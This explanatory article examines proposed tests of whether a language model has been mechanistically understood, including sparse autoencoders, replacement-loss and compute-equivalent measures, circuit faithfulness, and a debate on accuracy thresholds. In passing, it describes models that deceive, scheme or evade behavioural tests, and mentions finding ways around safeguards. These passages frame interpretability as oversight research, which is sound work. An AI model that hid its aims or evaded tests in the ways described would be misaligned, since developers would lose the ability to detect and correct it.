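# How to tell whether a frontier AI model has been mechanistically understood: the proposed tests and the dispute over them

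## What it would mean to understand a language model from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing the computation its internal parts carry out. Its main subject today is the large language model, which powers assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write the procedure that trains such a model, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Engineers can therefore read every number in a model and still not know why it produced a given sentence. Researchers have proposed several tests of whether an explanation of those numbers is good enough to count as understanding, but they disagree about what passing them would prove.

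### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for every token position in the text. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this vector, called the residual stream, as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds to. Write $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ and leave out some rescaling steps, and each layer does this:

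$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The Attn term is the work of attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, and the weights sum to one. It then adds a correspondingly weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term handles each position separately:

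$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron. One row of $W_1$ determines what the neuron reacts to, and one column of $W_2$ determines what it adds to the stream when it is active. The function $\sigma$ is a simple one that pushes negative values to zero or close to it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. The model's activations for an input are all the intermediate numbers it computes.

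Every component adds to the stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions. Researchers can ask what each contribution does, although later ones depend on earlier ones. They usually measure the quality of the predictions by the loss, which is the average, over a text, of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats.

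### A neuron that responds to French

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for neurons that track a single property of the text. They used models from the openly available Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). To find a neuron for French, they ran the models on European Parliament documents in several languages and averaged each neuron's activation over each passage. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise French passages from one neuron's average activation. For some neurons, the probes were very accurate. Recording activations token by token let them check that such a neuron was active across French text in general, and not only on, for example, French nouns.

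So far this is a correlation. The neuron could be active on French text without the rest of the model using it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by ablation, which means removing a part's contribution and seeing what changes. They held the neuron at zero for every token. In the 70-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 8% on average on French passages and hardly changed on other languages. If a passage had a loss of 3 nats, an 8% rise would mean that the model typically gave the right token about a fifth less probability than before.

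In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron that responds to French raised the loss by only 0.2%. The small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one about 524,000, so other neurons in the large model presumably carry much of the same information. "Responds to French" may describe such a neuron equally well in either model, but it accounts for far less of what the large model does.

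The effect of removing a neuron also depends on the value that researchers put in its place. Zero is a natural choice for a neuron that stays near zero on everything but French. Other neurons have a different resting value, and setting them to zero may put the model in a state that never normally occurs, which then causes some of the damage. Researchers often substitute an average instead, or the neuron's value on some other input. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses zero for one group of language-specific neurons and, for another group, the average activation on text in a different language.

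Even for this clear example, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the neuron has only one meaning. It also fires on French names in text that is not French. To prove it, someone would have to define what counts as French, then check the neuron's activity against that definition across billions of tokens. Worst of all, the neuron might also respond to something unrelated and so rare that a random sample of text would almost certainly miss it. The label may also be too coarse, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists one neuron that responds to French connectives and another that responds to French tokens indicating possession.

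### Features, superposition and circuits

Most neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models fire on many unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the smallest model that fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and a great many others. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Activity along one of these directions registers faintly along others, but this interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at once. Gurnee and colleagues give an example with the phrase "social security". Three neurons in one layer all fire on the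 phrase, and each also fires on many other things, but the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from everything else the researchers examined.

If models store concepts as directions in their activations, researchers need to describe those directions rather than individual neurons. In most of this literature, a feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent one concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the feature should change the related behaviour.

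The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It encodes an activation vector $h$ as a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $D(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found more than 30 million features in one of them, Claude 3 Sonnet, as its chief executive Dario Amodei recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). An SAE supplies only directions and strengths. A person, or more often another language model, has to read the texts on which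 a feature is most active and write down what it seems to stand for. And the rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, so part of the computation stays outside the dictionary.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and point to work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every feature. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped find the early evidence for superposition, now thinks the field misread that evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the cutoff for counting weak activations and on what counts as a single function. If the figure is roughly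 right, researchers could describe neurons directly and would need SAEs less.

A model's behaviour comes from parts, such as neurons and features, acting on one another. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

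Research on a German counterpart to the French neuron shows how to get from a single part to a circuit. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) separates two ways in which a neuron active on German text can affect a prediction. To measure the direct effect, the paper ablates the neuron by setting it to its average value and holds all later components at their activations from a normal run, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the output changes. To measure the indirect effect, it restores the neuron but gives the later components the activations they had when the neuron was ablated. It then looks for three-token sequences where the indirect effect is larger. In those cases, later layers are using the German signal to predict a particular continuation, which a description of the neuron alone would miss.

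### Three claims in one word

Suppose somebody now says that a whole model is understood. They could mean at least three things.

Understanding a language model from the inside could mean having a description of every part. For the larger Pythia model, this would require describing each of half a million neurons, or each feature in some dictionary, along with the attention heads and how all these parts combine. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out how to do this by reverse engineering, which involves splitting the network into parts, describing what each does, and checking the descriptions. Anthropic's interpretability team long had this aim, though Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that its priorities have since shifted.

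A more modest claim is that one can answer any particular question about the model when it comes up, such as why the assistant replied in French to an English letter signed "François", or whether it would have done so if the signature had been Polish. This does not require a full catalogue, and it is closer to how Sharkey and colleagues define understanding, as the ability to use knowledge of a model's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some practical goal. But "any question" covers far more than the questions anyone has tried, and some questions can be answered without knowing the mechanisms. For example, one can find out what the model does with a Polish signature by changing the signature and running the model.

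Or they could mean that enough is known to rule out dangerous behaviour. They would then be claiming that no prompt, in French or anything else, will get the model to help with a weapon or deceive its operators, even if nobody has tried that prompt. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But Gurnee and colleagues faced the same problem on a smaller scale when they could not rule out that one neuron also responds to a rare, unrelated trigger.

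None of these claims contains the others. A correct description of every part of a model might still leave open what the parts do together on a strange input, just as knowing every rule of chess does not tell anyone whether White can force a win. Amodei grants something close to this when he writes that even if researchers knew all the concepts and circuits in a model, there would still be a gap between that knowledge and its practical use. Conversely, a proof that some dangerous behaviour must pass through one small set of components would allow researchers to rule it out while most of the model stayed undescribed. No such proof has been published for a frontier model, but the possibility of one is a reason not to treat complete description as the only way to establish safety.

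### Why anyone needs a criterion

The question matters in practice because Anthropic plans to act on the answer. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei committed the company to the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The long-run aim is a kind of brain scan for AI that would have a high probability of finding a range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Amodei argues that developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot properly predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out. Talking to the model gives only weak evidence about deception, and he compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

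In the essay, Amodei says he would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, but he worries that very powerful systems could arrive before then, as early as 2026 or 2027. He also argues that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on interpretability results, because interpretability should serve as an independent check, like an exam the student has not seen.

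The 2027 goal of reliably detecting most model problems is hard to use as a criterion. Checking whether a method detects "most" problems requires an estimate of the total, including problems nobody has found yet. To show that it does so "reliably", researchers would have to measure its rates of misses and false alarms on cases where the answer is already known. The goal is also weaker than ruling problems out, because a scan that caught nine in ten would meet it as worded and could still miss the one that mattered.

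Two years earlier Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had proposed making understanding a safety standard in its own right, to be used alongside behavioural tests. Developers would have to show that they understand what sort of model they have trained and why training produced it, and the standard would grow stricter as models became more capable. Hubinger worried that a deceptive model would be a capable adversary trying to evade behavioural tests, and that if passing them became synonymous with safety, it might be almost impossible to get companies to do the harder work of understanding their models.

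Hubinger set two main requirements for any way of demonstrating understanding. First, it should not depend on a particular method, so that a developer could meet it with mechanistic interpretability or some other account of what training produced. Techniques might change a lot, and a standard tied to one of them would be harder to get accepted. Second, it should require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. In follow-up comments, Hubinger added that the evaluation should rest on worst-case guarantees, because good average results on a narrow set of inputs give the developer only about as much assurance as behavioural testing.

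Hubinger acknowledged in the proposal that nobody knew what proving that one understands a model would look like. He doubted that any model had yet been understood well enough to catch the failures that matter. He considered some existing techniques as possible starting points and found each of them insufficient.

Researchers have tried or proposed six kinds of test. In a replacement test, they swap part of the model for an explanation of it and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. To check a circuit, they intervene on its parts, or on everything outside it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. To measure coverage, they count how many of a model's parts, prompts or behaviours have an explanation. In a prediction test, they check whether an explanation lets them forecast what the model will do in situations nobody has yet observed. In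 an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it. Finally, when a deployed model does something its developers did not want, investigators can try to work out the cause from its internals.

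## Replacing activations with an explanation and measuring the loss

Replacement tests assume that if an explanation captures what part of a model does, it should work as a substitute for that part. They work for any explanation that a computer can run. In practice the substitute has mostly been a sparse autoencoder, and the usual way of reporting the results makes them look better than they are.

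### Inserting an SAE into a running model

Suppose researchers have trained an SAE on the residual stream after layer 20. They run the model on a text through that layer, which gives an activation vector $h$ at every token position. They then replace each $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction, $D(z)$, and run the remaining layers. Those layers receive only what the SAE's features can express, without the reconstruction error $h - D(z)$.

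Call the average loss under this substitution $L_{\text{inserted}}$. To put it on a scale, the researchers need two more runs on the same texts. One leaves the model alone and gives $L_{\text{original}}$. The other ablates the activations, usually by setting them to zero, and gives $L_{\text{ablated}}$. The loss recovered is then

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{inserted}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

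A score of 100% means that the loss with the SAE is as low as the original model's, and 0% means that it is as high as with the layer ablated. If the loss is 2 nats for the original model, 3 with the SAE and 13 with the layer ablated, the SAE has recovered $1 - 1/11$ of the loss, or 91%.

The shortfall looks small because it is measured against a terrible loss of 13 nats. A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would score $\ln 50{,}000$, or 10.8 nats, so the ablated model does worse than uniform guessing. Zeroing the stream erases everything the model has computed up to that point and gives the later layers inputs unlike any they had in training, so nearly any substitute does better. Suppose a program that ignores the text and always predicts tokens by their overall frequency scores 7 nats. It would recover 55% of the loss against the 13-nat baseline without explaining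 anything about how the model works.

Researchers can choose a less destructive baseline, such as the activations' average value or the token-frequency program. Against a baseline loss of 7 nats, the same SAE recovers only 80%. So two papers can report quite different scores for equally good SAEs, and a reader can't convert one score into the other without knowing the original and ablated losses.

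The loss also depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next, so two models can have the same loss on a token even if they give different probabilities to all the alternatives. Many researchers therefore also report the KL divergence, which compares the two models' full sets of probabilities and is zero only when they match.

### From loss to compute

Is an extra nat of loss a lot? One way to judge is to ask how much computation it would take to train a model with that loss from scratch. Expressed as a fraction of the original model's training compute, the answer is the compute-equivalent of the explanation. Finding it requires a scaling curve, which describes how loss falls as training compute grows. As an illustration, take

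$$L(C) = 1.7 + 0.3\,(C/C_0)^{-0.15}$$

where $C_0$ is the compute that went into the original model. The 1.7 is a floor, since some of what people write is unpredictable for any model. With the full compute the loss is 2 nats, as in the example above. For a loss of 3, $(C/C_0)^{-0.15}$ has to equal $1.3/0.3$, which makes $C$ about 1/17,600 of $C_0$. The SAE that recovered 91% of the loss has left a model about as good as one with a 17,600th of the training.

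A much better SAE might bring the loss to 2.1 nats. It would recover 99.1% of the loss, but its compute-equivalent would still be only about 15%. The table gives more values from the same made-up curve.

| Loss with the explanation inserted | Loss recovered (ablated loss 13) | Loss recovered (baseline 7) | Compute-equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 90.9% | 80.0% | 0.006% |
| 2.5 | 95.5% | 90.0% | 0.14% |
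| 2.1 | 99.1% | 98.0% | 15% |
| 2.01 | 99.91% | 99.8% | 80% |
| 2.005 | 99.95% | 99.9% | 90% |

The percentages diverge because training has sharply diminishing returns. Most of the drop in loss comes early, as a model learns common words and basic grammar, and the last tenth of a nat takes most of the compute.

The curve is invented, but its shape is close to a published one. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, fitted the results of many training runs with

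$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. If a developer divides a compute budget between the two in the best way, the part of the loss above 1.69 shrinks as compute to the power $-(0.34 \times 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28)$, or about $-0.15$.

Other fits give different exponents. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports roughly $-0.1$. Using that exponent in the illustrative curve, with everything else unchanged, lowers the compute-equivalent of the insertion at 2.1 nats from 15% to about 6% of the original compute. A compute-equivalent is therefore useful for distinguishing 90% from 10%, but much less useful for distinguishing 15% from 6%. It is also awkward to obtain because it requires loss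 figures for weaker models of the same kind, and outsiders often do not have those figures.

### One SAE in GPT-4

The best-known measurement of this kind dates from 2024, when an OpenAI team trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, then the company's leading model. The activations came from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, and training used 40 billion tokens. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that inserting the SAE raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute (pretraining is the main phase of training, on large amounts of text). A footnote gives the conventional score "for completeness", which is that the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss when measured against zero ablation.

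On the illustrative curve, a score of 98.2% would correspond to about 3% of the compute, so the curve is only a rough guide to GPT-4. But it correctly shows that even very poor explanations get high scores, because zeroing the residual stream does so much harm. Gao and colleagues proposed the compute comparison for this reason.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher now at Goodfire, took the 10% as the best reported result and thought most SAEs did worse, probably between 1% and 10%. He suspected that people outside the field did not realise this, because papers reported losses on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but the two look the same size on that scale. These figures are for one SAE at one layer. Following a computation through the model requires inserting SAEs at several layers at once, and the errors may well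 accumulate.

Bushnaq's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear what the 10% means for understanding. It does not show that the SAE has captured a tenth of GPT-4's features. A small model performs poorly because it never learned the rarer facts and skills. GPT-4 with a damaged layer might keep many of those and fail at things a small model does easily, or it might not, and the average loss is not enough to tell which. Gao and colleagues also used contexts of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledge may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

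### The part that SAEs miss

In 2024, Gurnee tested whether the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is just noise with no effect on later layers. The test used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments. Gurnee replaced each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at exactly the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the SAE's errors, which Gurnee called pathological, changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, as measured by KL divergence.

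Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, thought the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Lee and Heimersheim built each random error from the difference between two other activations, either real ones or synthetic ones with matching statistics. These errors generally did about as much damage as the SAE's, although the match varied considerably from layer to layer. So SAE errors probably do a typical amount of damage for errors along directions the model uses. That explains why they did more damage than Gurnee's random errors, but inserting the SAE still degrades the model just as much.

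A larger dictionary reduces the error up to a point. But Gao and colleagues found that their measurements of reconstruction error fitted much better if they assumed that some error remains however large the SAE is. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) looked for this remaining error in SAEs for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map to predict the SAE's error from the original activation. It predicted about half of the error, and they call the rest nonlinear error.

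In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided the number of features active at once was held fixed. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve levels off with about 19% of the variation in the activations unexplained, including about 12 percentage points of nonlinear error. These are extrapolations, and the levelling-off may not hold for SAEs much larger than any in the study. But the large SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as the small ones, which would be unexpected if each increase in size corrected a random subset of the errors.

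The nonlinear error also affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues restored one component of the error at a time, each accounted for a share of the extra loss in proportion to its size. Letting more features be active at once reduces the nonlinear error but makes the explanation of each token longer. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more than searching harder for the best feature strengths. If their extrapolation is right, bigger SAEs of the current kind will never reach 100%, and some of what the model stores in its activations is not a sum of a few directions.

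### Decomposing weights, and going back to neurons

Even a perfect SAE would describe only the vectors that pass between layers. How the weights turn one vector into the next would still need explaining. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple ones,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

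where each piece responds to a single input direction $v_c$ and writes along a single output direction $u_c$. A separate network learns to estimate, for every token, which pieces the model needs. If the decomposition is right, one should be able to delete the others for that token and see little change in the output.

Deleting all the supposedly unneeded pieces together is too easy a test. Suppose one piece raises the score of the token "Paris" and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an explanation could omit both and still pass, even though the model uses both. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that any combination of these pieces be removable, in whole or in part. They cannot try every combination, so during training they sample some at random and use an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones.

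The researchers applied the method to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model they had trained themselves. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. This produced about 10,000 working pieces, of which about 205 mattered at a typical token. The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats. With every piece switched on, the loss was 2.72, equivalent to training with 82% of the pretraining compute. That result is mostly a check that the pieces add up to the original weights. When the researchers kept only the pieces with some estimated importance, the loss rose to 2.94, equivalent to 12% of the compute. A stricter cutoff lowered the compute figure to 8%. Removing random amounts of the unneeded pieces gave 27%.

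Bushnaq and colleagues consider their result favourable compared with GPT-4's 10%, since they replaced nearly a whole model and the OpenAI team replaced one layer. They knew of no other work that reported a compute-equivalent. But the two models differ greatly in size, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. The percentages are also measured differently. Bushnaq and colleagues read theirs off the model's own training curve, so 12% means as good as the model was 12% of the way through its training. This somewhat inflates their figures, because a model partway through a run tends to be worse than one whose training was planned to stop there, an effect that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* demonstrates for learning-rate schedules.

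The most worrying result came from the search for damaging combinations of deletions. After 20 steps of optimisation, the chosen deletions changed the model's output by a KL divergence of 0.83, and the generated text still made some sense. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, and the output had almost nothing to do with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but if deleting some combination of pieces can wreck the output, those pieces are not simply irrelevant.

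*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of splitting weights that takes less compute. It approximates each matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so that every intermediate unit has only a few connections on either side. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way gave a loss of 3.90 nats, and fine-tuning the nonzero values on about 16 million tokens lowered it to 3.44. A model with equally few nonzero weights, trained from scratch on over a hundred times as much text, reached 3.45.

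The fine-tuning makes the result harder to interpret because it trains the substitute to predict text, and some of the improvement may come from learning new ways to do that rather than from copying GPT-2 more closely. A low loss after fine-tuning therefore shows that a sparse model can do the job, but not necessarily how the original does it. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix. When they tested the original form of Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, it could not match the other methods' loss even on one matrix of GPT-2 Small. Rival methods often do worse when someone else runs them, so this is only mild evidence against the decomposition.

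The two methods can also give different decompositions of the same weights, and there are infinitely many others. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tries to narrow the choice by tying each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes, and demonstrates this on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B.

Perhaps the most surprising replacement result comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which compared a model's own neurons with transcoders, sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's outputs from its inputs. At each token, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept roughly the 50 most active neurons in a layer and set the rest to zero. This worked badly on its own, but adding one learned linear map after it brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, first on Gemma 3 4B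 and then on several other models.

The pruned neurons achieved a better loss than the transcoders even though they reconstructed the activations much less accurately. So much of what transcoders reproduce in the activations seems to make little difference to what the model predicts. The result fits Cammarata's suspicion that researchers gave up on neurons too early. But Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that transcoders are much better at representing very specific things, such as two-word phrases, and that a neuron's weaker activations often mix several meanings.

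Replacing every MLP layer at once remains hard. Barez and colleagues report that the cross-layer replacement models Anthropic uses to trace circuits match the original model's top prediction on only about half of prompts, unless researchers add the errors back in.

### Copying without explaining

A substitute can also score well without explaining anything. The full set of the model's own neurons, for example, reconstructs its activations perfectly. Gao and colleagues give a subtler example, in which an SAE with infinitely many features could assign a separate one to every possible activation. It would use one feature at a time and make no errors, but nobody would learn anything from it. Researchers therefore report the loss together with the number of active features, and they want further evidence that the features mean something.

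The most direct remedy is to run the model on the explanations themselves, which is the version of the test that comes closest to measuring understanding. Gao and colleagues tried this with the SAE features of GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they automatically generated a description, simple enough for a program to apply, of the short token patterns that activate it. They then replaced the real feature strengths with those the descriptions predicted and ran the rest of the model. At best, it predicted text better than a table of which token tends to follow which, a low bar for a 12-layer transformer. Most of what the SAE had preserved was lost, though the descriptions could express only very simple patterns, and richer ones would presumably do better.

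Researchers more often check the features with separate metrics, which have their own problems. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on Pythia-style networks with random weights, which contain no learned computation. In many settings, both the SAEs' reconstruction scores and the scores for automatically written descriptions of their features were similar to those for trained models. Random networks still preserve a lot of structure from the text they process, and the SAEs may be picking up that structure. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, when training compute is limited, reconstruction error can stop improving while SAEs trained from different random starting points still have features hardly more alike than random ones.

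Many researchers compare SAEs using SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of them and found that two should not be used. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned an accidental association, for example from data in which all the doctors are men. It then removes the SAE features most linked to the unwanted attribute and measures how much the bias falls. The other, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether this harms other classifiers.

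With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. The perturbation test was also very noisy. When Chanin ran it repeatedly on one SAE, removing 50 features and changing only the random seed, the average score was 0.094. A single run of each of two SAEs could show which was better only if their scores differed by at least 0.083, nearly as much as the average score itself. On artificial data, where the true features are known, when the test removed many features, the correlation-removal score fell as the SAEs' real quality rose.

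The other tests did better but had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and compared them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics differed between the variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. Reconstruction metrics are therefore the most sensitive for comparing SAEs, even though good reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features.

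### How close to 100% is close enough?

All this would matter less if a rough explanation were good enough. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, published in December 2023, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Nanda (2023) debated how good an explanation needs to be. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were sceptical of the field. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the French-neuron study and led interpretability work at Google DeepMind, defended it.

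Greenblatt and Shlegeris pointed out that, measured by loss, GPT-2 Small is already most of the way from an ablated model to GPT-4. An explanation that recovers that much of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only things that GPT-2 could do, and GPT-2 is not a safety concern. They roughly estimate that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than about 98% of the loss leaves a model that performs like its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The baseline for this estimate is a program that predicts from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens, which is much harder to beat than zero ablation. Whatever makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-3.5 could then lie entirely in the missing 2%. An explanation probably needs to cover that part to show whether a model is scheming, that is, hiding its real aims from its developers, which is the reason for a bar of around 99%.

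Nanda suggested measuring how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation accounts for. The reply was that this only rescales the percentage, and somebody still has to decide how high it must be to count as understanding.

Greenblatt has set out a stricter standard for complete success. For a randomly chosen part of the model, it should almost always be possible to understand that part well enough to account for "90% of the bits of optimization" that training put into it. For a whole model, Greenblatt takes this to mean that one could use the explanation to build an AI as good as the original would have been with 90% of its training compute. On the illustrative curve, that AI would have a loss of 2.005 nats, or 99.95% of the loss recovered. Choosing the part at random matters because researchers tend to publish explanations of the parts that they were able to explain. Greenblatt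 expects the explanation of a trillion-parameter model to be at least 100 million words long, or about 200,000 pages.

Nanda was not convinced that anything like 99% is necessary, and said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if it were. One of his objections was that ablation itself does damage. Replacing an activation can change the overall size of the stream, which later layers are sensitive to, or remove one of two components that normally cancel. Some of the lost performance might therefore come from the substitution, even if the explanation omits nothing important. The sceptics saw no reason to assume this. They thought the obvious interpretation of a large error was that the explanation was wrong in an important way.

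Nanda suggested training a linear function on top of the explanation to correct for such side effects. Shabalin and Piotrowski later did something similar with their pruned neurons, and a single linear map turned a bad substitute into one that beat transcoders. So Nanda was at least partly right. But the map was trained to reproduce the original model's predictions, so it may have supplied some of the missing content as well as correcting the distortion. Nobody has shown that a similar fix would raise the GPT-4 result from 10% to anything near 90%.

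He also thought that most of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from being 1% better everywhere, and he cited evidence of this pattern in much smaller models. If so, researchers could explain those places without first explaining 99% of everything. This seems plausible, but it also makes the average loss the wrong measure, since an explanation could score 99% and miss every one of those places. The three of them discussed a better test, in which researchers would pick a task that small models cannot do and see whether an explanation preserves 80% of the large model's advantage on it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected any attempt to fail, and Nanda was not very hopeful either.

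An explanation may be useful long before it is complete. Knowing roughly why a model refuses some requests could be enough to predict a new way around its safeguards, whatever the loss figures are. Greenblatt and Shlegeris did not object to using partial explanations this way, as long as researchers compare the results with what simpler methods achieve on the same task. They were more doubtful about explaining only the components that matter for safety, because it seems very hard to explain those to a high standard without understanding the components they depend on. Nanda made an exception for plans to list every feature in a model and conclude that none is deceptive, where he thought the bar would have to be something like 99.9%.

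## Testing whether a circuit really produces the behaviour

A circuit claim covers only one behaviour on one kind of input, and attributes that behaviour to a small subset of the model's parts. Researchers usually test it in two ways. They ablate everything outside the circuit, and if the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient. They also ablate the circuit itself, and if the behaviour disappears, the circuit is necessary. Both tests are easier to run than to interpret, partly because models have backup components that can take over from ablated ones, and partly because researchers have to replace whatever they remove with something.

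### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

Much of the debate goes back to one circuit in GPT-2 Small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to get this right is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

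The circuit does roughly this with attention heads. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where. At the final word, "to", other heads use this record to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit has 26 heads, including various helpers. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running whenever they tested the circuit, and GPT-2 Small cannot do the task without those layers.

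Wang and colleagues measured performance as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before the model converts scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John".

They then ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing its activation with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No single name is the right answer in these sentences, so the average preserves the information that a name should come next, but not which name.

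### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues call a circuit $C$ faithful to a model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ is the average score difference. Their circuit had a gap of 0.46 and kept 87% of the model's performance.

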